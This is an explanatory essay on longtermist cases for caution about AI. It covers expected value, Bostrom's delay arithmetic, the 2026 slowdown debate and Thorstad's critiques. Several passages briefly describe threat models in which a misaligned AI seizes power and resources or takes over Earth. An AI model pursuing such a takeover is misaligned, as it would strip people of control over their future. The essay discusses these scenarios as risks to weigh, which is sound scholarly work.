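# Longtermist Arguments for Caution about AI, and How the Public Weighs Its Risks and Benefits

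## Strong longtermism, expected value and degrees of caution

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important choices anyone makes today. The working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) states this view precisely. AI is relevant because some researchers think that advanced systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A common argument is that so much value lies in the future that even a small chance of losing it to AI justifies extreme caution. This argument depends on a theory of choice under uncertainty and a view about whose lives count, and "caution" can refer to measures as different as a research grant and a worldwide ban.

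### Expected value and existential risk

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a coastguard crew with one boat can either save 10 people on a sandbank for certain or head for a sinking ferry, with a 20% chance of arriving in time to save all 100 people aboard. Going to the sandbank has an expected value of 10 lives saved. Going to the ferry has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20, so a crew that maximises expected value would choose the ferry, even though it has an 80% chance of saving nobody.

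The decision is judged this way by what the crew knew when they left harbour, however the night turns out. Philosophers call value in this sense *ex ante*. Greaves and MacAskill use expected value as their working measure of *ex ante* value, but they word their thesis so that someone with a different rule for choosing under uncertainty could also accept it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or drastically and permanently reduce its potential to develop well. Besides extinction, the essay lists catastrophes that people survive, such as a global totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes. In another, a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) takes power and creates a nearly worthless future, but keeps some humans alive, much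 as humans conserve giant pandas. Human extinction would not qualify if humanity left successors who carried on everything worth having, because the potential of Earth-originating life would have survived.

Greaves and MacAskill describe two kinds of long-term worry about AI, takeover and entrenchment. In a takeover, a system improves its own design until it far exceeds human abilities, then seizes resources and power because these help it achieve whatever aims it has. In entrenchment, an authoritarian government builds such a system first, uses it to dominate the world, and eventually leaves it in charge so that the ruler's ideology outlasts him. Either scenario could leave the universe populated. An AI that had taken over might settle other star systems and fill them with digital workers whose lives mattered morally, in which case the loss might be in the quality of future lives rather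 than their number. "AI catastrophe" here means any existential catastrophe that advanced AI causes, whether or not every human dies.

### What strong longtermism claims

The thesis has two clauses, both about the most important decisions that people face today. Under clause (i), any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. Under clause (ii), any option close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts at a surprisingly distant date, say 100 years after the decision. An option is close to the best if its benefit is a large proportion of the largest benefit available, where wasting the money or time counts as zero benefit. If clause (i) is true, a decision-maker can identify the leading options by looking first at far-future effects alone.

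Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism only for societies and individuals deciding how to spend money on any cause, and for individuals choosing a career. They call it possible, but far from obvious, that far-future effects also dominate government policy decisions within a single field, and many decisions about AI regulation seem to be of this kind. Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000. They regard that as a large benefit, and argue only that some spending on the far future does many times more good.

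The argument so far concerns which options are best. This is separate from what people ought to do, because many moral theories forbid some acts that would have the best results. A surgeon can agree that it is better for five patients to live than one, and still refuse to kill one patient for his organs to save the others. Philosophers call claims about value axiological and claims about duty deontic, and Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism in both forms.

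They get from value to duty by what they call a stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, a person ought to choose an option close to the best. They claim that today's most important decisions meet these conditions, so the people who face them have this duty. In support, they point to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries and even accept danger that morality would not ordinarily demand.

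The argument is compatible with some acts always being wrong, and Greaves and MacAskill deny that a better long-run future would justify atrocities. They apply the argument to a donor choosing between charities and a graduate choosing between careers, where it is most convincing because neither choice violates anyone's rights. A government that bans a line of research, however, coerces the researchers and may deprive patients of treatments. Governments often restrict dangerous work, so the argument may also support such bans, but showing this requires further justification.

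### Whether preventing births is a loss

If a virus made every human permanently infertile but did no other physical harm, everyone now alive would live out a normal lifespan, and the last person would die in a little over a century.

On the impersonal view, the value of possible future lives counts no matter who would have lived them. On this view, the virus has destroyed nearly all future value. The lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates of the number of future lives is a hundred trillion (10¹⁴), assuming humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. That is more than 10,000 future lives for each person alive today.

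On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, which here means people alive now. The virus still does great harm, because people who wanted children cannot have them and the last generation grows old with nobody to look after it. The hundred trillion people who would never exist add nothing to the loss, because never existing is not a misfortune for anyone. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would still be terrible on this view, because about eight billion people would lose their lives.

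Greaves and MacAskill build their main case on a total utilitarian measure, which values a future by the sum of the welfare in it, but they argue that the case survives several changes in population ethics. They use climate change to answer those who give no weight to people whose existence depends on our choices. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will alter which people those are, because it changes who meets whom and when they conceive. If welfare created no duties in such cases, governments might have no duty on that ground to limit warming, which Greaves and MacAskill think is plainly wrong.

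The reply works well against the view that future people never count. It is weaker against the view that anyone who comes to exist should have a decent life, but nobody is owed existence. Someone who holds this second view can object to people having to live on a ruined planet, yet believe that nobody is wronged if the planet is empty.

### From safety spending to a ban

The mildest form of caution about AI is to spend more on safety research and policy without slowing development. Stronger measures are, in increasing order, slowing development, pausing it temporarily, and banning it with no end date. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes measures that slow the growth of capabilities, such as limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research, from longer testing of a finished model before release, which does not slow that growth.

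Greaves and MacAskill calculate the expected value of spending to reduce the risk from AI. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1% or more, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Together, these figures imply that the spending would cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If a hundred trillion lives lie ahead, every $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on bednets. On their main estimate of a trillion trillion future lives (10²⁴), every $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

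They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind. They also say that the argument depends on how neglected such work is, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

The calculation for safety spending does not carry over directly to slowing AI down. Safety spending uses money that could have done good elsewhere, but slower development also postpones whatever benefits AI would bring, so anyone defending it has to show that people would use the extra time to make the technology safer. The case for a pause depends on what rival companies and countries do in the meantime, and pandemics and nuclear weapons would remain threats throughout. A permanent ban has a further drawback for longtermists in particular, because Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenarios for the future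 population include conscious digital beings, who may never exist without advanced AI.

Their formal proof has the same gap. To establish clause (i), they first exclude any option that does net expected harm in the near future. This is harmless when the choice is between charities, but it would exclude slowing AI if the losses to people in the coming decades outweighed the protection it gave them.

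Even a measure that is certain to lower existential risk can be wrong by longtermist standards. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but whose authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving future without this government has a value of 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it has a value of 95. A ban on AI that required similar powers to enforce could fail in the same way, while a modest slowdown might not. Nick Bostrom argues that even a very long delay loses little value compared with what a small cut in existential risk would gain, which is a reason to favour the stronger measures.

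### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) presented the statement as a call to slow down, but the signatories requested only the means of doing so, which *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder) describes as the ability to brake if necessary. Dario Amodei, a signatory and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going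 seriously wrong. Two days later President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) linked his position to competition with China. On 30 November Amodei called for legislation. He wants Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, and wants the government to have the power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). Anthropic has meanwhile put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

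In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports slower AI development but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the US could without losing.

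Much of this dispute is about how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far more than the year or two in Amodei's September essay. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. Even the wider gap might only just allow a one-year slowdown and would not allow one of many years, which is why Lifland thinks the US probably needs an agreement with China.

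## The argument from a small risk to extreme caution

A twenty-year slowdown would be far harder to negotiate than a one-year slowdown, but either would be a tiny part of a future that lasts a billion years. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), examines what this implies for anyone who values future lives as much as present ones. The paper is about technological progress in general, but together with Bostrom's later work on existential risk, it supplies most of the argument that even a small chance of an AI catastrophe justifies extreme caution.

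### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Bostrom estimated how many people could be supported by the energy of stars that nobody is using yet. He took the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If computers powered by each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. Each century of delay in settling it therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ a second. When Bostrom counted only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

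On these figures, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, but Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should still choose safety over faster technological development whenever the two conflict. A billion years of settlement, with 10³⁸ lives in each century, would contain about 10⁴⁵ lives. Starting a century late would lose one ten-millionth of them, while going extinct beforehand would lose them all. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He added that someone who counts only existing people would have to weigh speed against safety, since those people may die while they wait. He returned to that problem in 2026.

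In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how much future life an existential catastrophe could prevent. His lowest figure assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Biological humans spread across the accessible universe could live a total of 10³⁴ years. Minds running on computers could have 10⁵⁴ years of experience, equivalent to 10⁵² ordinary lives.

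If the lowest figure is correct, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom also assumed that the highest figure had only a 1% chance of being correct, and valued a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more, but both numbers are so large that the error doesn't affect the argument.

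He derived a rule from these estimates that he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and said there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever anyone does, so a follower of maximin would have to plan as if extinction were coming. Bostrom joked that, under this rule, everyone ought to start partying. A follower of maxipok considers probabilities, so they would welcome a measure that cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% even though the worst case stayed the same. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom explained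 that the risk to minimise is the total that humanity will face over time, from every source. He also said that maxipok would go wrong if some possible future were far worse than extinction, because it might then be right to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid that future.

### The five premises

Bostrom's reasoning applies to AI only with some further claims about AI itself. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

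1. The future may hold astronomically more value than the present.
2. Delaying advanced AI would forfeit little of that value.
3. An AI catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of it.
4. Caution about AI lowers the total chance of forfeiting it.
5. People should maximise expected value, even when the probabilities are tiny.

If all five premises are true, people should accept a very long delay in return for a very small reduction in risk. Premises 1, 2 and 5 come from Bostrom, although he described the treatment of extremely small chances as an unresolved problem. Premises 3 and 4 are partly predictions about technology and politics. Someone can accept all of Bostrom's moral assumptions and still reject premise 4, for instance because pandemics and nuclear weapons would still threaten humanity during the delay.

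### How much delay a cut in risk is worth

Suppose humanity's future ends *L* years from now if no catastrophe occurs, and each year is worth one unit. Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe that reduces the future's value to zero. Developing AI without delay then has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *L*.

A delay of *T* years lowers the risk by *r* but leaves only *L* − *T* years to enjoy, so its expected value is (1 − *p* + *r*) × (*L* − *T*). Delay is better when *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *T* / (*L* − *T*). If *p* is small and *T* is a tiny fraction of *L*, delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than about *T*/*L*.

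The rule overstates the loss from delay. It assigns no value to the *T* years of waiting, though billions of people would be living through them. It also leaves out that a high risk of catastrophe reduces the expected loss from delay, because the postponed future is less likely to arrive. If *p* is 20%, the threshold falls to 0.8 × *T*/*L*.

If *L* is one billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, which matches Bostrom's figure, and cutting it by one in a million justifies a delay of a thousand years. The extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September would be justified if it reduced the risk by one or two in a billion. By this rule, even someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million should accept a 500-year halt if it would eliminate the danger.

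Many people will take that last result as a sign that something has gone wrong. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". It is meant to show that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes, but it also implies that they should impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar example. If 10²⁴ future lives are at stake and the alternative is buying bednets, it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to cut existential risk by one part in 200 trillion.

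The spending example needs an enormous number of future lives, because it compares them with lives that bednets could save now. The delay rule depends instead on how long the future lasts. The number of lives cancels out, since doubling the population of every future year doubles both the loss from delay and the gain from safety. Someone who dismisses space settlement and digital minds as science fiction, but expects people to live on Earth for another billion years, should therefore accept as much delay as someone who expects Bostrom's 10⁵² lives over the same billion years.

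| Expected length of the future | Cut in risk that pays for one year of delay | Delay that one percentage point pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| 10 million years | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |

The million-year row is based on the lifespan of a typical mammal species. The row below it corresponds to a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years, which Greaves and MacAskill assumed in a 2019 draft of their paper. The top row shows how long humanity could expect to survive if it faced a 1% risk of extinction every century indefinitely. Even in that case, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but the row contains no thousand-year delays.

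### What delay costs

Premise 2 would be false if waiting did some damage that the rule leaves out. The expansion of the universe may do such damage, because every year it carries some galaxies permanently beyond humanity's reach. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year. Over 10 million years, that adds up to 0.2% of the total, a fifth of what a one-percentage-point cut in risk would gain.

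Adding the lost galaxies to the years lost from a billion-year future gives a combined loss of 1.2 parts in a billion for each year of delay. A one-percentage-point reduction in risk would then justify a delay of about 8 million years instead of 10 million. The combined figure probably overstates the loss, because a civilisation able to reach other galaxies could also outlive the Earth.

The assumption that every year is equally valuable matters more. A civilisation spreading through space at a steady speed would fill a volume that grows with the cube of time. If its value were proportional to that volume and its end date were fixed, starting late would mean losing the final years of growth, when it would be largest. Total value would then vary with the fourth power of *L*, so a short delay would lose about 4*T*/*L* of it, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay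 of 2.5 million years.

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Nick Beckstead considers the opposite possibility, that further periods of human flourishing have diminishing marginal value. If so, the years lost to delay are the least valuable ones, and the loss from waiting is less than *T*/*L*. But a catastrophe would also destroy less value, which weakens premise 1.

Under any of these corrections, a pause of ten or twenty years would still sacrifice very little of the future's value. Bostrom described even a delay of several million years as brief, because a civilisation limited by the speed of light would take billions of years to reach 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain.

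All the calculations so far give a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill admit in their 2019 draft that their argument would fail from the outset if future well-being were discounted at 1% a year. At that rate, everything after the first century makes up only about 37% of the value of an endless future. A year's delay would lose about 1% of all future value, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify roughly one year of waiting.

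They call a zero rate fairly uncontroversial and know of no moral philosopher who would defend a higher one. But the expert survey they cite shows that economists are more divided. Of its respondents, 38% favoured a rate at or near zero, and the median among the others was 1%. The philosophers' position is stronger, because a 1% rate would make one death today as bad as about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, merely because of the date.

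Finally, a delay has to end, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. Humanity would survive but never reach technological maturity, which he defines as close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is physically achievable. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and he suggests that constant surveillance might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

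Bostrom includes artificial superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilisation could build. A permanent ban on advanced AI could therefore be an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if everyone living under it was safe and comfortable. He also thinks that the longer such a plateau lasted, the more likely it would be to end, through either renewed progress or collapse.

The chance that a pause becomes permanent can easily matter more than its planned length. With a billion years ahead, a ten-year pause loses one part in 100 million of the future through delay. If it also had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to permanent stagnation, the expected loss from that would be 10,000 times greater. Premise 2 is therefore very secure for a pause that ends, provided that future lives are not discounted, but it does not support a permanent ban.

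### Why funding safety is easier to justify than a pause

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of safety spending would cut existential risk by one in 100,000. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, which is a highly conservative reading of expert opinion. Experts tend to say between 1% and 10%, and the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill also assume, based only on their own judgement, that the money would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes.

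Even with only a hundred trillion future lives, the lowest population figure considered, safety research would still do more good than bednets if the estimated cut in risk were nearly 4,000 times too large. On the same estimate, with the middle figure of 10¹⁸ future lives, $100 spent on safety research is worth a million lives.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for other dangers are less favourable. On the lowest population figure, $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves 0.02 future lives and $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003. The same money spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives, more than either. Of the three longtermist options, only AI safety research saves more lives than bednets on cautious assumptions about the size of the future, and it is also the one for which they say there is no hard quantitative evidence. A reader who distrusts both huge population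 estimates and guesses about AI has little reason to accept their conclusion.

Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to the next billion dollars spent in a field that had very little money. When Greaves and MacAskill were writing, the Open Philanthropy Project was the only major foundation with a key focus on the safety and governance of advanced AI, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. The first billion dollars can pay for the most promising projects, and later billions would go to weaker ones. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly argue that the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal form of it, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true.

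A pause needs a separate justification. By the *T*/*L* rule, a cut in risk of one in 100,000 would be worth 10,000 years of delay if a billion years lie ahead. The rule gives the value of the cut, whatever causes it. Greaves and MacAskill estimated the effect of funding researchers, which is not evidence that stopping development would have the same effect.

A pause also has to be compared with other ways of reducing the risk. If a government could achieve the same reduction by funding research, without delaying new medicines or giving up income, it should do that first. The pause would then have to be justified by how much further it reduced the risk. That further reduction might be large, because on Greaves and MacAskill's figures 99% of the original risk would remain after the first billion dollars of spending. A ten-year pause would need to remove only one part in 100,000 of a 0.1% risk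 to make up for the losses from waiting.

With a threshold this low, the delay itself seems to do almost no harm, but a pause that raised the risk even slightly could do far more. If a pause let a less careful developer take the lead, and so raised the total risk by one in a million, it would do a hundred times more damage than ten years of waiting. On the impersonal view, then, the value of a temporary pause depends almost entirely on whether it makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely, and hardly at all on its length.

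Bostrom's advice on AI was much milder than his figure of 10 million years might suggest. In his 2014 talk he said he wanted AI to arrive "a little bit slower" than it otherwise would, mainly to leave more time for preparation. He also hoped the leading project would be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures. He did not think the case for slower progress was decisive, because someone who expected another technology, such as nanotechnology, to wipe out humanity soon might reasonably want to try AI first.

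## How much value depends on surviving this century

The delay calculations took the length of the future as given. But to enjoy a billion-year future, humanity has to survive ten million centuries, and the people most worried about AI tend to think this one is very dangerous. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If later centuries are just as risky, humanity will probably not last long whatever anyone does now. This possibility casts doubt on premise 1, that the future may hold astronomically more value than the present. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*.

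### If the risk never falls

Thorstad starts with a model of Ord's in which every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Multiplying each chance by *v* and adding the results gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 4*v*. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

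Suppose people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, *r*, but cannot affect later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, including this century and everything expected after it, so the expected gain is *fv*. At a risk of 20%, survival is worth 5*v*, so removing all of this century's risk raises the total expected value from 4*v* to 5*v*. The gain can never exceed *v*, and halving the risk from 20% to 10% does as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%.

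Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. It is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 2% a century but only 0.05*v* if it is 20%, because at the higher risk humanity would probably meet another catastrophe soon after escaping one. In this model, high estimates of existential risk therefore weaken the case for reducing it, although people usually cite them as a reason to do more.

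The model greatly reduces even Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, that every $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives. If each century has ten billion lives and a constant 20% risk, the same cut in risk saves 0.05 lives per $100, only twice as many as bednets. Humanity could then expect to last about 500 years, so under the delay rule a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify about five years of delay instead of 10 million.

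Thorstad also considers what happens if later centuries are more valuable. If every century has the same value, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 0.1*v*. If value grows in proportion to time, it is worth 0.5*v*, and if value grows with the cube of time, as it might during steady expansion through space, it is worth 60.5*v*. With cubic growth and a risk of only 0.2% a century, the figure is 75 million *v*, so growth produces astronomical values only when the risk is already low. Reducing the risk in every future century doesn't add much value either. If the risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth just 45*v*.

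### The time of perils

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level for good. Suppose it falls to 0.01% a century as soon as this century ends. The future is then worth about 10,000*v* if humanity survives, so reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 100*v*. That is 2,000 times what the same reduction is worth under a constant 20% risk.

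At ten billion lives a century, 10,000*v* is a hundred trillion lives, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. So even in their cautious estimate, they assume, in effect, that humanity will become extremely safe.

The danger also has to end soon. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% a century until the perilous period is over:

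| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of a long life afterwards and should put a lot of effort into surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

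### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

A drop from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. The usual explanation for today's high risk is that people have invented technologies powerful enough to destroy humanity. Future technologies will presumably be even more powerful, so anyone who expects the risk to fall needs to explain why.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large drop in risk, and examines some of the virtues Ord lists. If countries united, their common government would consider harm to everyone, not just to the citizens of one country. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make existential risk at most about twenty times more important to them. Governments could also become more patient, but voters would probably reject one that was much more patient than they are.

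Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people become richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk may rise for several centuries and then fall exponentially towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come mainly from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although every country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

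Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. A colony on Mars would help little against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

The remaining possibility is that AI itself ends the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this aside as too complicated for his paper. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) relies on it, arguing that very advanced AI has a real chance of practically eliminating extinction risk for billions of years. Of these mechanisms, only this one could plausibly produce a huge drop in risk within a century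 or two, though nobody has shown that it would.

A commenter on the post points out that this changes the longtermist argument. In this version, the dangerous technology that threatens a vast future also makes that future possible, if used well. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has no reason to accept this version. Those who accept it have a strong reason to be careful with AI, but also a reason to oppose a permanent ban, which would leave humanity in the perilous period.

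### Three corrections to longtermist estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. He begins with Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The claim is correct if it refers to the total risk over the next billion years. But to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. People alive today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have little control over the risk in the millions of centuries after that.

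Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything except the threat in question. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent to reduce biological risks by 1%. Using their highest estimate of those risks, and assuming that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, they put it at between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, more than the roughly $100 he gives for the best global health charities.

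The third correction concerns population. Longtermists often estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, while demographers try to predict how many will be born. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe. With that population, if AI safety spending reduces risk by as much as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, each $100 would save 0.02 to 0.03 lives, about as many as $100 spent on bednets.

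Thorstad acknowledges that projecting fertility over many centuries is very uncertain. Groups that have many children could eventually make up most of the population, though he notes that their birth rates are falling too and that their descendants may not want large families. The projection also leaves out digital minds. Thorstad thinks a digital population designed to expand might fill the available space far more reliably than humans would.

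The results are sensitive to these assumptions even if humanity settles space quickly. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and preventing extinction does more good than global health spending if the later risk stays below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad assumes instead that each colony takes a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, and the risk then has to stay below about 0.15% a century.

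### A small credence in a vast future

These corrections make a vast future less likely without ruling it out. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that longtermists need only that possibility. Expected value is an average over every model that someone takes seriously, so even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes can outweigh a 99% chance of low ones, unless an equally large chance of something terrible cancels it out.

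Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% a century, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Surviving the century is then worth about 105*v* instead of 5*v*, and $100 spent on AI safety saves about one life, some 40 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets. The possibility of a safe future adds more to the expected value than the constant-risk model does as long as its probability is above one in 2,000. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar calculation with much larger numbers. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first, the stakes fall by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if Bostrom's 10⁵² lives are a serious possibility.

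A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* objected that a very long future is likely only if the risk in later centuries is almost zero, and that believing this requires absurd confidence about the distant future. The commenter later withdrew the objection because the risk can fall gradually. Surviving for many centuries is evidence that the typical risk is low. If the risk is one in 5 this century, one in 6 the next, one in 7 the century after, and so on indefinitely, the expected length of the future is infinite.

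But the sum grows extremely slowly. Over a billion years, the future is worth only about 58*v* under this pattern if every century has the same value. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, the total is about 40 million *v*. A gradual decline in risk can therefore make the stakes astronomical over that period only if civilisation also becomes much more valuable.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, published in December 2025, Thorstad answers that nobody has justified the 1%. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures every living being for a very long time. He argues that the right response is to explain why the scenario is implausible, which is easier than inventing an equally powerful but benevolent counterpart. By the same standard, longtermists need to show that the time of perils is plausible.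 The version behind the largest estimates requires the risk to be 10% to 20% now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a 1% chance, or even one in 100,000.

He adds that longtermists cannot keep making the same reply to different objections. With a hundred trillion future lives, AI safety spending starts out 4,000 times better than bednets. Multiplying by 1% to allow for doubts about the time of perils leaves it 40 times better, but multiplying by 1% again to allow for doubts about population makes it worse than bednets. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of a trillion trillion lives, AI safety spending would still be better than bednets after six such reductions, but not after seven.

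Chappell replied in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration. He objected that *High risk, low reward* found the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" and treated this as enough to reject the hypothesis. He is right that it isn't enough, because an unproven hypothesis can easily have a probability above one in 2,000. Thorstad's list of claims also exaggerates how much the hypothesis has to explain. Someone who thinks this century's risk is only 0.1% needs it to fall by a factor of ten, and natural risks alone are only about 0.01% a century.

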